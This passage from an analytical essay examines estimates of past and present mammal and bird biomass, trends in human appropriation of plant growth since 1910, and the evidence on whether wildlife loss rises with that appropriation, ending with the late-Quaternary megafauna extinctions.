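Later researchers disagree about the total his paper implies for wild land mammals before the extinctions. Bar-On and colleagues take it to be about 0.02 billion tonnes of carbon, or 120 million tonnes of live weight. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, read it as 200 million tonnes. The difference is about four times the weight of all wild land mammals alive today.

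Manzano and colleagues think both numbers are much too low. They estimate that 62 million square kilometres of land could support open, grazed vegetation. They assign 10 tonnes of herbivores to each of those square kilometres and 1 tonne to each of another 71 million square kilometres, leaving out Greenland and Antarctica. The total is about 700 million tonnes. They also cite a 2016 study by Felisa Smith and co-authors whose data add up to about 800 million tonnes. They trust that study more than Barnosky's estimate because it fits the amount of methane, which grazing animals produce, in old air bubbles in polar ice.

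Their figure of 10 tonnes per square kilometre comes from places such as the Serengeti, the North American prairie before 1800 and Spain in 1750, where a royal survey counted the livestock. Many of these places are known for their herds, so the estimate may have the same weakness as Santini's. African protected areas with medium or high plant growth average only about 7 tonnes per square kilometre, which would lower the total from 700 million tonnes to about 500 million. Manzano and colleagues reply that farms and fences around many of those parks block migration and keep herds below their natural size. Their case for a baseline well above 120 million tonnes is strong either way, but 700 million is an upper estimate because it assumes good conditions over a great deal of land.

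The size of the decline in wild land mammals depends on the baseline. If they once weighed 120 million tonnes, they have lost about 100 million (83%), while humans and domesticated mammals have gained about 1,100 million. If wild land mammals once weighed 700 million tonnes, they have lost 680 million (about 97%), and the gain is only about one and a half times the loss. The higher baseline makes the idea of a fixed supply much more plausible over the long run. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, a genetic study of 139 surviving species, estimates that megafauna lost 92% to 95% of their mass over the past 50,000 years, which is between the two figures.

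The baseline for 1850 is more certain, though only slightly so for land mammals. Manzano and colleagues use figures for the plains bison before 1800 that imply a total of about 32 million tonnes, spread over 3.1 million square kilometres. The estimate for all wild land mammals in 1850 is 50 million tonnes. The dates differ, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but unless the bison had already declined steeply by 1850, only about 18 million tonnes would remain for elephants, deer and all other wild land mammals. Even if the true 1850 figure was three times the estimate, wild land mammals would have lost about 130 million tonnes since then, far less than the 900 million tonnes that humans and livestock gained.

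The baseline for whales is also uncertain. *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales* estimates populations before whaling from catch records, models and expert opinion. For 47 species without such information, it assumes that the original population was the same as today's, which probably makes the past total too low.

### Poultry and wild birds

Bar-On and colleagues estimate that poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes and wild birds about 11 million. Their figure for wild birds is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of two estimates. The first, 24 million tonnes, comes from multiplying 300 billion birds by an average of 80 grams. The second, 5 million tonnes, is extrapolated from the measured densities of about 900 species. Wild birds make up 14% of all bird mass under the lower estimate and 44% under the higher one.

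Poultry probably outweigh wild birds, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence that cattle outweigh wild mammals. Our World in Data concludes that poultry weigh more whichever method is used, but it also mentions a 2021 estimate by Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell of 50 billion wild birds, with a range from 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion. At 80 grams each, 2.1 trillion birds would weigh 168 million tonnes, more than five times as much as all poultry. Other researchers strongly criticized that study, and its upper limit is unlikely to be right.

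### What mass leaves out

The wild share of mammal mass can fall because wild mammals are lost or because the mass of humans and livestock grows. Between 1850 and today, it fell from about 50% to 5%. Growth in human and livestock mass would have reduced it to 15%, which is most of the fall, even if no wild mammals had been lost. With no such growth, the loss of wild mammals would have reduced it to 23%. The share also doesn't show whether wild animals starved after losing their habitat or were shot by hunters. Most of the wild mass lost after 1850 was at sea, so the 95% share now made up of humans and livestock is poor evidence that taking the land's plant growth removed the wild animals.

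Mass is also a bad guide to the number of species. Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their mass since 1850, but only about 2% of their species have gone extinct. On land, species can go extinct with little change in total mass. Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025) reports that ten species account for about 40% of wild land mammal mass. The white-tailed deer has the largest share, at 2.7 million tonnes. Its numbers in North America are back to roughly what they were before European colonization, probably helped by the decline of wolves. A 10% increase in these deer would add 270,000 tonnes, far more than the 5 tonnes or so that would be lost if the Malagasy giant rat went extinct. Greenspoon and colleagues accept in the 2023 census that biomass "is not a direct indicator of conservation status".

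The figures don't measure how well the animals live, so they count a tonne of caged hens the same as a tonne of hens in a meadow. They also give more weight to large animals than to numerous small ones. Bats make up about two-thirds of individual wild land mammals but less than a tenth of their mass. Anyone who thinks each animal's experience matters would need to know how many animals there are and what their lives are like.

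## Does more human output mean more plant growth taken?

Between 1910 and 2005, the world's population nearly quadrupled and its economic output grew more than 17-fold, but human appropriation of plant growth (HANPP) only about doubled. If HANPP had grown as fast as the economy, it would have reached about 120 billion tonnes of carbon in 2005, twice as much as all the world's land could grow.

Krausmann and colleagues reconstructed this history for up to 161 countries, calculating HANPP for 1910, 1930, every tenth year from 1950 to 2000, and 2005. Some countries have no usable statistics for 1910 and 1930, so the researchers scaled up from the countries that do, using each one's share of its region's total in 1950.

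| | 1910 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| HANPP, billion tonnes of carbon a year | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| HANPP as a share of potential NPP | 13% | 25% |
| HANPP per person, tonnes of carbon a year | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| HANPP per dollar of GDP (1990 prices), kilograms of carbon | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Cropland, million square kilometres | 7 | 13 |
| Growth lost on cropland, share of potential | 49% | 21% |
| Growth harvested on cropland, share of potential | 41% | 69% |

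In the standard estimate, HANPP grew by 116%. Low and high estimates, which allow for uncertain harvest data and different assumptions about soil erosion and deforestation, range from 99% to 129%. Even the top of that range is less than half the 274% growth in population. Over the whole period, each 1% of population growth was accompanied by about 0.6% growth in HANPP, and each 1% of economic growth by about 0.3%.

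Nearly all of the fall in HANPP per person, to 2.3 tonnes, came after 1950. In the four decades before that, capture grew almost as fast as population, so HANPP per person was still 3.7 tonnes in 1950.

Not every estimate shows capture growing more slowly than population. NASA's *Human Consumption of Global Plant Production, 2005* describes satellite-supported research in which the share of plant growth needed to supply people rose from 20% to 25% between 1995 and 2005. That share grew by a quarter while the population grew by about 14%. The researchers attributed the rise to higher consumption per person and population growth. The period was short, and they measured the plant growth required for consumption, not the growth missing from ecosystems. Still, their result is a reason not to treat the long decline in HANPP per person as a general rule.

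### Why capture lagged behind output

The fall in HANPP per person since 1910 combines two changes of about equal size. People harvested less plant matter each, and they lost less growth for each tonne they harvested. HANPP fell from about 2.1 tonnes per tonne of harvest in the first half of the twentieth century to 1.6 tonnes by 2005.

Higher crop yields explain most of the second change. In 1910, plants on cropland grew on average only about half as much as natural vegetation would have. Farmers harvested 41% of potential growth, 49% never occurred, and about 10% remained for other species. By 2005, better farming had turned much of that lost growth into crops. Farmers harvested 69%, 21% was still lost, and about 10% again remained for other species.

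Any benefit to bystanders came from land that farmers didn't plough. At 1910 yields, the crops of 2005 would have needed about 22 million square kilometres instead of 13 million. Not all of the difference counts as land saved, because the population might not have grown so much without the extra food. Krausmann and colleagues calculate that higher yields supplied 49% of the increase in human consumption of plant matter since 1910. More intensive land use was also the most important driver of HANPP worldwide from 1910 to 2010, according to *Read about spatial patterns of global land-use intensification in the 20th century* (2021), a notice from the Vienna university BOKU about a later reconstruction.

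The harvest per person fell mainly because of fossil fuels. Since 1961, food production per person has risen by an average of 20% everywhere except in the former Soviet Union, and people have also used more timber for purposes other than fuel. But coal, oil and gas replaced so much firewood that the total wood harvest per person declined. Tractors also replaced horses and oxen, which had needed a lot of land. In Austria before 1950, feeding draught animals took 15% to 20% of all farmland and plant harvest.

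Livestock also grazed less for each tonne of meat, milk and other animal products, down from 29 tonnes of dry plant matter in 1961 to 17 tonnes in 2005. Part of this drop only shifted demand from pasture to cropland, because farmers raised more pigs and poultry, which hardly graze, and gave cattle more feed crops. Better animal husbandry and the disappearance of draught animals also contributed, but Krausmann and colleagues could not separate the causes.

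For lack of historical data, they assumed that the growth lost to soil degradation rose and fell with grazing. If pastures became more or less productive for other reasons, their estimate would not show it.

HANPP per dollar fell much further than HANPP per person, mostly because food and timber now make up a smaller part of the economy. A family whose income doubles doesn't eat twice as much, and may spend the extra money on a telephone or a dentist. In the harm formula, the overlap between what people use and what wildlife needs shrank.

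Dollars are arguably a poor measure of physical output, but HANPP also grew more slowly than physical output itself. The energy contained in the world's crops and crop residues rose nearly fourfold between 1910 and 2005, from 41 to 155 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), while HANPP on cropland roughly doubled.

### Different regions, different paths

In the industrial West, HANPP rose from 18% of potential growth in 1910 to 23% in the 1980s and then stopped rising, even though their economies kept growing. In Asia, Africa and Latin America, the share doubled or tripled over the century.

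The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe mostly followed the Western path until 1990. Then the communist system and its farming collapsed, production fell, and HANPP dropped from 22% to 16% of potential plant growth. This is good evidence that output drives HANPP.

Total HANPP per person also varies widely. In 2005 it was 5.8 tonnes of carbon in Latin America, 3.5 in the West, 2.6 in Africa and 1.3 in Asia. Latin America's figure is high partly because ranchers raise a lot of beef, some of it for export, on unproductive pasture that used to be forest. Asia combines high yields with diets low in meat, and it imports much of what it consumes.

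A low figure can also reflect hardship. Africa's HANPP per person fell from 5.8 to 2.6 tonnes, but Krausmann and colleagues write that this decline "is not comforting". Yields stayed low, livestock numbers per person fell considerably, and the region came to rely more on imported food. Lost productivity grew faster there than in any other region.

### How much of the West's stability is imported?

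A country can stop taking more plant growth from its own land by importing more. Embodied HANPP, which assigns the plant growth taken to make products to the people who consume them, can show whether this happened.

Kastner, Erb and Haberl (2015), in *Global Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production for Biomass Consumption*, calculated the plant growth taken to supply the European Union's consumption from 1986 to 2007. For the average member country, imports, including those from other EU countries, accounted for 29% of this growth in 1986 and 41% in 2007. The total for EU consumption rose slightly. In 2007 it was 5.3 tonnes of dry matter per person, compared with 4.5 tonnes taken on the EU's own land.

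The EU therefore depends on land elsewhere, but that dependence grew too slowly to explain two decades of stability. The EU's net imports of farm products rose from 334 million tonnes in 1987 to 391 million in 2007. The increase is only about 2% of the plant growth behind EU consumption.

Imports add more to global HANPP than their weight suggests. On average, producing a tonne of crops or wood took 4.3 tonnes of plant growth in the EU and 8.0 in South America, the EU's largest supplier. Some of that gap reflects different products, such as beef from cleared forest. But where the products are alike, moving production to less efficient land raises global HANPP even if consumption stays the same.

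North America, unlike the EU, was a net exporter. In 2007 it took 9.4 tonnes per person on its own land, but its people consumed products that required only 7.7. Its total net exports were larger than the EU's net imports, and Oceania was also a large net exporter. By this accounting, the West as a whole did not stabilize its own HANPP by shifting production to poorer countries.

Another method gives rich countries a much larger share of the responsibility. *Demand-side insights for steering human appropriation of net primary productivity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses tables of purchases between industries to trace plant growth through manufactured goods and services as well as food. It estimates that 30% of global HANPP crossed borders through this trade in 2017. Japan's consumption took more than five times as much plant growth as land use within Japan, while consumption in Australia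 and Canada took 61% less than land use there.

In high-income countries, imports supplied 71% of the plant growth behind consumption, and exports accounted for 45% of the growth taken on their land. If both percentages are for the group as a whole, its consumption required nearly twice as much plant growth as was taken on its land. However, the tables combine all farm products into eight sectors and assume a single price within each. A buyer who pays double for the same weight of fruit therefore appears to use double the plant growth, which probably inflates the figures for rich countries.

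Wang and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2017 the United States reduced both the plant growth taken on its land and the growth used to produce what it consumed. In Japan, the first amount hardly changed and the second fell. Trade explains part of how much plant growth rich countries take, especially in Europe and Japan, but neither study suggests that it explains why their total stopped rising.

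### Projections to 2050

In 2013 Krausmann and colleagues projected that HANPP would reach 27% to 29% of potential growth by 2050 if past trends continued. They estimated this in three ways. In the first, they assumed that the world economy would grow by 246% while HANPP per dollar fell by 66%. In the second, they assumed that population would grow by 43% while HANPP per person kept falling in each region. In the third, they held consumption of finished plant and animal products at 0.3 tonnes of carbon per person and assumed that HANPP per unit of consumption would fall by 26%, towards Asia's level.

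Adding energy crops and wood fuel to the population-based scenario would raise HANPP to 44%. This assumes 250 exajoules of bioenergy a year on top of the about 50 at the time, which was the upper end of what an IPCC report considered possible. The projection already assumes that farming continues to become more efficient.

Data since 2013 provide only a weak test. If the change from 2005 is linear, the trend scenarios imply a rise of roughly 1 percentage point over 13 years. Wang and colleagues' figures for the gap between HANPP and a proposed safe limit imply the same rise, from 29% in 2004 to 30% in 2017. But their separate estimate of total HANPP in 2017, 14.9 billion tonnes, is only 23% of the potential growth they use, so the agreement may not mean much. Matej and colleagues put the share at 19% in 2020, well below the projected path, but they used different methods, so the figures can't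 be compared directly.

Wang and colleagues projected HANPP by combining the efficiency trend of 2004 to 2017 with five standard scenarios for population and economic growth. In the two scenarios where HANPP grows fastest, it passes 47% of potential plant growth, the limit they adopted as safe, by 2035 or 2040. It would then have risen about 17 percentage points in 18 to 23 years, compared with 1 point in the previous 13.

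A likely reason is that the model can't project changes in the structure of the economy. If people keep spending the same share of a growing income on food and wood, HANPP rises steeply. Over the twentieth century, most of the fall in HANPP per dollar came from that share falling, so the projections leave out the main source of past decoupling.

### Where the pressure went

Much of what slowed the growth of HANPP increased other pressures on the environment. Water withdrawals for farming grew fivefold during the twentieth century, faster than population. The world's irrigated area doubled in 50 years, from 1.5 to 3.1 million square kilometres. People also doubled the amount of reactive nitrogen in the environment. Plants can use nitrogen in this form, but it pollutes rivers when it washes off fields. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* attributes 55% of the atmospheric nitrogen fixed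 in 2007 to the Haber–Bosch process, which runs on fossil fuels and supplies most nitrogen fertilizer.

Farming and fertilizer production used 13 exajoules of energy in 2005, much less than the 114 exajoules by which the energy in crops and residues had grown since 1910. But they also emitted carbon dioxide, polluted water and damaged soil, and HANPP measures almost none of this harm. The capture of plant growth slowed partly through practices that increased harm from waste.

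The bioenergy scenario gives a rough idea of the size of this substitution. Producing 250 exajoules a year from plants would add about 16 percentage points to HANPP. Getting the same energy from coal, oil and gas adds almost nothing to HANPP, but it releases carbon that had been underground for millions of years.

People who think that harm follows output can fairly reply that a lower HANPP per dollar doesn't help animals while total HANPP keeps rising, because animals live on the plant growth that remains. World HANPP grew throughout the period Krausmann and colleagues studied, and the sharp fall in the former Soviet bloc followed an economic collapse. This supports the weaker claim that HANPP and output tend to rise together.

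Plant growth taken does not always rise in proportion to human output. Western HANPP stayed level for decades while output grew, mostly because farmers wanted larger harvests and households preferred coal and oil to firewood. Concern for other species played little part. An agent that is indifferent to bystanders may still take less of what they need if something else serves its purpose better. Bystanders are protected only as long as the substitute remains the better choice, and a large return to plants for energy would remove much of that protection.

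## Does wildlife decline further where humans take more plant growth?

Land that people use has fewer species than comparable natural land, and mapped estimates of species loss tend to be larger where HANPP is higher. But when researchers compared field surveys from around the world, they found no clear relation between the number of missing species and the change in plant growth. Harm to wildlife tends to be greater where people take more plant growth, but the relation is much too loose to be proportional.

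### What the species–energy hypothesis predicts

Warm, wet places where plants grow fast usually have more species than cold or dry ones. In 1983 the ecologist David Wright proposed an explanation based on an island's energy supply, which is its area multiplied by its plant growth per unit area. A larger supply feeds larger populations, which are less likely to die out, so more species can coexist. In 1990 he applied the same reasoning to people, arguing that if they divert part of the supply, some wild populations become too small to last.

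Ecologists write the hypothesis as S = kE^z, where S is the number of species, E is the available energy, and k is a constant for the region and the group of species. The exponent z, usually between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the number of species responds to energy. If people take a share h of the energy, the share of species lost is 1 − (1 − h)^z, whatever the value of k. With z = 0.25, taking a quarter of the energy leaves 0.75^0.25 ≈ 0.93 of the species, a loss of about 7%.

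| Energy taken | Species lost if z = 0.15 | Species lost if z = 0.25 | Species lost if z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 29% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 68% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 90% |

Species losses start slowly and accelerate as humans take more of the energy. With z = 0.25, taking the first half of the energy eliminates 16% of the species, while taking the last hundredth eliminates 32%. If the formula is right, the loss rate at today's level of capture is a very poor guide to the losses that near-total capture would cause.

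The exponent 0.25 is only an illustration. It is common in the related rule that links the number of species to the area of their habitat, but it may not hold for plant growth that people remove. Differences between tundra and rainforest reflect millions of years of evolution as well as the food supply, and a farmer who halves the food supply doesn't change that evolutionary history.

It also matters whether the tests count species or individual animals, and most count species. Wright reasoned that the number of animals rises roughly in proportion to energy, so taking 25% of the plant growth would remove about 25% of the animals but only 7% of the species. Someone who accepts the hypothesis could therefore conclude that harm is proportional to capture if they care about individual animals, but not if they count species.

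The table also leaves out where people take the energy. If they take 78% of potential growth on a third of a region, as in the illustrative wheat field, and nothing elsewhere, they take 26% of the region's growth. With z = 0.25, the farmed third loses 32% of its local species, so the average place in the region loses about 10%, compared with 7% if people took the same total evenly across the region. But the region as a whole can keep species that its fields have lost, because they may survive in the forest next door.

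### Losses on the map

To test the hypothesis on used land, researchers need to know how many species lived there before people used it, but they rarely have this number. In 2004, Helmut Haberl and co-workers avoided this problem by comparing plots of Austrian farmland, and reported more species where more plant growth remained. A global test needs some estimate of the original number of species.

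Reiter, Plutzar and colleagues (2023), in *Human appropriation of net primary production as driver of change in landscape-scale vertebrate richness*, used data from wilderness to estimate how many species would be lost because of human capture of plant growth. They sampled 3,575 squares, 20 kilometres on a side, with almost no land use. Across these squares, they related the number of bird, mammal and amphibian species to plant growth, world region and whether the square was on an island. These factors explained 79% to 93% of the variation in species numbers. They then applied the relation to the rest of the world's land twice, once with potential growth and once with the growth left after human appropriation (HANPP). The difference between the two results is the expected loss.

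They compared this expected loss with a reconstruction of actual and impending losses built from habitat conversion, records of extinct species and national lists of threatened ones. The correlation was 0.68 for mammals, 0.60 for amphibians and 0.57 for birds. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two maps have in common, which is 46%, 36% and 32%.

The expected losses were also too small. For each additional species lost in the reconstruction, the expected loss rose by only 0.33 species for birds, 0.40 for mammals and 0.55 for amphibians. Reiter and colleagues suspect this gap is partly because the reconstruction overestimates losses. It gives each square a single habitat, so a woodpecker counts as lost from a mostly farmed square even if it still nests in a remaining wood.

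A more serious problem with the reconstruction is that nobody observed most of the losses in it. The researchers started with maps of where each species is known or thought to live, then removed the species wherever its natural habitat had been replaced. HANPP maps also depend on land-use data. When a forest becomes a wheat field, HANPP rises and the forest species are removed from the map, whether or not anyone has checked which animals are still there. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the use of land-use data in both measures.

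Places with more species also have more to lose. If a rainforest with 500 species and a heath with 50 each lose a tenth, the losses are 50 and 5, and almost any two methods of estimating them will rank the rainforest first. Reiter and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the correlation, but point out that a model that predicts the number of threatened species is useful to conservationists regardless.

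Their study also doesn't test the steepening curve. It used a type of regression for counts in which each extra gram of plant growth normally multiplies the number of species by a fixed factor. In such a relation, the first gram people take removes the most species and the last gram removes the fewest, which is the reverse of Wright's formula. The two forms can predict similar losses when people take a moderate share of plant growth, but very different losses when the share is near 99%.

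Many of the same researchers had already tried to separate the damage done by converting land from that done by using it more intensively. In *Relative effects of land conversion and land-use intensity on terrestrial vertebrate diversity*, Semenchuk, Plutzar and colleagues (2022) divided the land into landscapes about 9 kilometres across at the equator and calculated how many native mammal, bird, reptile and amphibian species could persist in each under its present mix of land uses. The average used landscape stands to lose about 15% of its species, with roughly 11 percentage points due to conversion to cropland, pasture and other uses, and less than 4 due to land-use intensity.

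The study measured land-use intensity in two ways, with HANPP and with a set of figures such as fertilizer use and livestock density. The global averages hardly differed, at 14.6% and 15.1%, but the results for individual landscapes differed by up to 25 percentage points. So even among measures of land use, HANPP works well as a global average but can be far off for a single landscape.

The 15% loss comes from a model that uses HANPP as an input. Semenchuk and colleagues took the effect of intensity from an earlier analysis of field surveys and applied it to their maps, so their result isn't independent evidence that higher HANPP reduces the number of species. In their model, the average loss would rise from 15% to 27% if people cleared no new land but used all the land already in use at high intensity, mostly because of heavier use of forests and natural grazing land.

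Their figures also allow a rough check on z. The average landscape, counting wilderness, stands to lose a little over 11% of its species. For the capture of 20% to 25% of plant growth to explain all of that loss, z would have to be about 0.4 to 0.55, roughly twice the illustrative value. Uneven capture would lower the required z somewhat. The rest of the gap may be harm that land use does in ways other than removing food.

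### Counts on the ground

PREDICTS is a database of published field surveys in which ecologists sampled natural sites and sites used by people in the same area. *Human modification of land cover alters net primary productivity, species richness and their relationship* (Deng, Beale and colleagues, 2024) matched 11,849 of its sites with satellite estimates of plant growth. The surveys cover plants, fungi, vertebrates, and invertebrates such as insects and spiders.

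The study distinguished minor changes, such as logging that leaves the land forested, from major ones, such as replacing grassland with crops. Compared with their natural counterparts, sites had on average 18.3% fewer species after minor changes and 23.8% fewer after major ones. Plant growth, by contrast, was 13.4% higher after minor changes and 5.3% lower after major ones.

If species loss came mainly from a smaller food supply, the sites where growth fell most should have lost the most species. Deng and colleagues found no significant relation of that kind, even after subtracting the growth that people take from cropland. Their p-value was 0.12, meaning that a pattern at least as strong would occur by chance about one time in eight if there were no relation. Species numbers tended to fall whether growth rose or fell, except in open shrubland.

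This result matters for the wilderness method. Deng and colleagues found more species at more productive sites, as the hypothesis predicts, but this pattern across places didn't carry over to changes that people make in one place. Reiter and colleagues had to assume that it would. Their model predicts a gain in species on irrigated land in the Nile Delta and the Indus valley, where crops leave more growth behind than the desert would have produced.

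However, a null result from noisy data is weak evidence of no effect. The satellite product estimates plant growth in squares 500 metres wide, but an ecologist may have sampled only one hedge or patch of trees in a square. Such mismatches tend to hide a real relation. The analysis also includes plants, which don't eat the growth that people take, and it found weak trends in different directions in different ecosystems.

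The evidence from American birds is no stronger. Mueller, Ovando-Montejo and Lant (2026), in *Is HANPP a Stressor of Bird Species Richness?*, examined whether the harvest of crops, timber and grazed plants reduces the number of bird species in the counties of the mainland United States. In a simple regression, the harvest had a marginally significant negative effect. But neighbouring counties have similar climates and birds, so they aren't independent evidence. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for this, for the size of each county and for whether it lies on the coast.

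The researchers had hoped to calculate a "biodiversity footprint", the number of species lost for each tonne of plant matter harvested, but concluded that for American birds such a figure would be "speculative and imprecise". Their result is weaker evidence about the number of birds, because a county keeps a species on its list until the last pair has gone. A county could lose nine-tenths of its meadowlarks without any change in the data. The test also covers only the harvested part of HANPP, not the growth lost when farmland replaced natural vegetation.

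### Equal harvests, unequal damage

If each unit of captured growth caused the same damage, the least harmful way to produce more food would always be the one that adds least to HANPP. Clearing natural vegetation for crops adds a lot to HANPP, while raising yields on existing fields adds little and may even lower it, as in the illustrative wheat field.

Ceaușu, Leclère and Newbold (2025), in *Geography and availability of natural habitat determine whether cropland intensification or expansion...*, compared two ways of producing more maize, soybean, wheat and rice: ploughing up natural vegetation and raising yields. They used PREDICTS surveys to model how local wildlife changes with land use, crop yields and the amount of natural habitat nearby. Then, for every mapped landscape where farmers already grow one of the crops, they calculated what would happen if production rose by 1% in each way.

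The three measures are richness, abundance and range size. Richness is the number of species in a sample, and abundance is the number of individuals. Range size is the average area each species occupies worldwide, weighted by how common the species is locally. It rises when widespread species such as house sparrows replace species found in few other places. The table gives the percentage of each crop's area on which higher yields had a better outcome than expansion. Expansion had the better outcome on the rest.

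| Crop | Species richness | Abundance | Keeping species with small ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 29% | 41% | 74% |
| Soybean | 83% | 36% | 71% |
| Wheat | 64% | 34% | 72% |
| Rice | 57% | 63% | 48% |

On 71% of the maize area, then, the option that takes more plant growth leaves more species. The damage from an extra tonne of grain depends on the crop, the place, the farming method and the measure of harm. In landscapes with a lot of natural vegetation, higher rice yields were associated with more species. Ceaușu and colleagues speculate that this is because flooded paddies serve as temporary wetlands.

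But if farmers everywhere raised all four crops to the best yields attainable in their region, about three-quarters of the map squares would lose species, and the median change would be a loss of 8.7%. A 2017 study by Laura Kehoe and co-authors put the maximum loss at 7%. The newer estimate uses the same database but distinguishes between crops and accounts for nearby natural habitat. Ceaușu and colleagues think simpler models average out opposing effects.

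Supporters of high-yield farming have a good answer to part of this, because the comparison covers only landscapes that already contain farms, where the remaining natural vegetation has already lost a median of 11% of its species. Ploughing up an unfarmed landscape would do much more harm, as Ceaușu and colleagues acknowledge. Regional studies that follow individual species usually find that more of them do well when farmers concentrate production on less land. Yield, habitat and the other measured factors in the models also explain only 5% to 35% of the variation, and most of the rest comes from differences between the original surveys. The exact percentages in the table are therefore uncertain, but they would have to be very wrong for one option to be better everywhere.

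### The planetary boundary for HANPP

Some scientists have proposed a safe limit for HANPP as part of the planetary boundaries. *Pushing closer to catastrophe*, an article by the American advocacy group Population Connection, puts the global limit at 10% and the start of high risk at 20%, and reports that HANPP was 30% in 2025. Wang and colleagues adopted a limit of 47%, nearly five times as high. Different baselines and definitions can explain some of the gap, but limits this far apart don't look like estimates of a single known point at which ecosystems fail.

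Stenzel and colleagues leave the planetary threshold to further research and use local thresholds. They calculated HANPP and EcoRisk from a simulation of the world's vegetation, for each half-degree grid square (about 55 kilometres across at the equator). EcoRisk measures how far an ecosystem has moved from its earlier state, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *A vegetation model based indicator measuring the risk for ecosystem destabilization (EcoRisk)*, Stenzel, Breier and colleagues compare recent conditions with those of 1550 to 1579. They combine changes in the mixture of trees, grass and bare ground with changes in the stocks and flows of carbon, water and nitrogen, and give less weight to changes in places that already varied a lot.

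In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Biointegrity data viewer*, a place leaves the safe zone when HANPP passes 5% or EcoRisk passes 0.35. The high-risk levels are 23% and 0.55. By the two indicators together, 60% of the world's land is now beyond the safe limit and 38% is at high risk, up from 37% and 14% in 1900, according to the institute's press release, *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state* (2025).

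HANPP and the area counted as degraded have both grown a great deal since 1900, but these trends don't by themselves show that harm to wildlife increases with HANPP, because HANPP is also used to measure the harm. If a place counts as degraded once people take more than 23% of its plant growth, the degraded area will expand as they take more, whether or not wildlife declines.

Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by choosing limits that match other evidence, which makes the limits less arbitrary. In *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change*, they compared their maps with ten other indicators, including the biodiversity intactness index, a forest integrity index and the human footprint index. However, the human footprint index maps the density of human structures and activity, and in their slides on EcoRisk the researchers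 themselves class it with HANPP as a measure of human pressure. Agreement between those two shows only that pressures occur together. The biodiversity intactness index is a better check because it draws on field surveys, though mapping it worldwide again requires estimating wildlife from land use.

EcoRisk measures the response to human pressure separately from the pressure itself, but it doesn't count animals, so it can't show whether wildlife declines further where people take more plant growth. It also rises with land conversion itself. Replacing a forest with wheat changes the vegetation and the stored carbon at once, so EcoRisk and HANPP increase together. The 60% figure indicates how much land people have altered, but not how many animals or species that land has lost.

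### Is the missing plant growth the cause?

Reiter and colleagues think it plausible that a smaller food supply causes some losses directly, but say their data can't separate this from the other effects of land use. Where people take a lot of plant growth, they also break habitat into fragments, disturb animals and spray chemicals. Skylarks that disappear from a wheat field may have run out of insects to eat, lost their nests to machines or been poisoned, and the map shows high HANPP and one fewer species in all three cases.

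In the surveys by Deng and colleagues, species were missing even where plant growth had increased, which suggests that the other causes matter a great deal. Some animals also disappear where people don't use the land. A fungus has spread among amphibians in relatively untouched areas, which may be one reason HANPP predicts amphibian losses imperfectly.

The delay between clearing and extinction makes the relation harder to see. After people clear most of a forest, a few long-lived animals may survive in the remaining patches for decades, although there are too few to sustain the population. Ecologists call these expected losses an extinction debt. Semenchuk and colleagues calculate how many species will remain after these extinctions, whereas field surveys record the species present at the time. If the debt is large, surveys understate the eventual loss, and two places with equal capture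 can look very different because people cleared one much earlier.

Species that move in have the opposite effect. When a forest becomes pasture, grassland birds may arrive. Field surveys count them, but Semenchuk and colleagues leave them out because they are interested in native species. Their 15% and the field surveys' 18% to 24% therefore measure different things in different groups of species, so the rough similarity between the figures is less reassuring than it seems.

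Comparing farmland with nearby natural sites can miss earlier losses of species. Ceaușu and colleagues found smaller differences between natural and farmed land in regions that people transformed about 2,000 years ago than in regions transformed within the past 500 years. A likely reason is that the most sensitive species disappeared long ago throughout the old farming regions, including from their woods. Such early losses may also help explain why Deng and colleagues found no significant decline in Europe.

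Better evidence would come from following the same places while the amount of plant growth people take changes and other pressures stay constant. Researchers could pay randomly chosen farmers to leave part of their grain unharvested, and count the birds on those farms and on others for several years. The global studies instead compare different places at roughly the same time. The former Soviet bloc offers a closer test, because HANPP fell there after farming collapsed. But abandoned fields are also no longer ploughed or sprayed, so a wildlife recovery there wouldn't show that the extra food caused it.

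## Can a population that uses few resources do great harm?

Hunter-gatherers ate a tiny fraction of what the land's plants produced, yet they were probably the main cause of the loss of most of the world's largest land animals. In New Zealand, no more than about 2,500 people wiped out the moa, a group of large flightless birds, within roughly 120 years. A population that uses little plant growth can therefore still do great harm to other animals, though whether hunted animals count as "bystanders" is debatable.

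### What disappeared

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of land mammal weighing a tonne or more that lived during the last ice age and the warm period before it. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. The extinct species included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Few small animals, plants or sea creatures died out in the same period.

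Most of the large mammals that survived also appear to have declined, although losing competitors might have helped them. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Juraj Bergman and co-authors estimated past population sizes from the genomes of 139 living species. They found declines in 126 of the species (91%), and the largest species declined most. In their model of the worldwide trend, populations fell by about 3% between a million and 50,000 years ago, and by a further 89% since then.

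They then estimated totals for all large land mammals, including 197 extinct species and 121 living ones for which they had no genome. The earlier figures are averages from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago, and the percentages were calculated from unrounded data.

| | Earlier average | Today | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of animals | 1.1 billion | 80 million | 93% |
| Biomass, billion tonnes of carbon | 0.03 | 0.001 | 95% |
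| Energy the animals use, petajoules a day | 8.9 | 0.7 | 92% |

The estimates run up to the present, so farming and guns account for part of these declines. But the extinct species made up about 62% of the earlier biomass, and most of them had probably disappeared before people in their region began farming. The fossil record clearly shows that these species died out, but their exact share of the biomass is uncertain.

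### Reading a population's history from one genome

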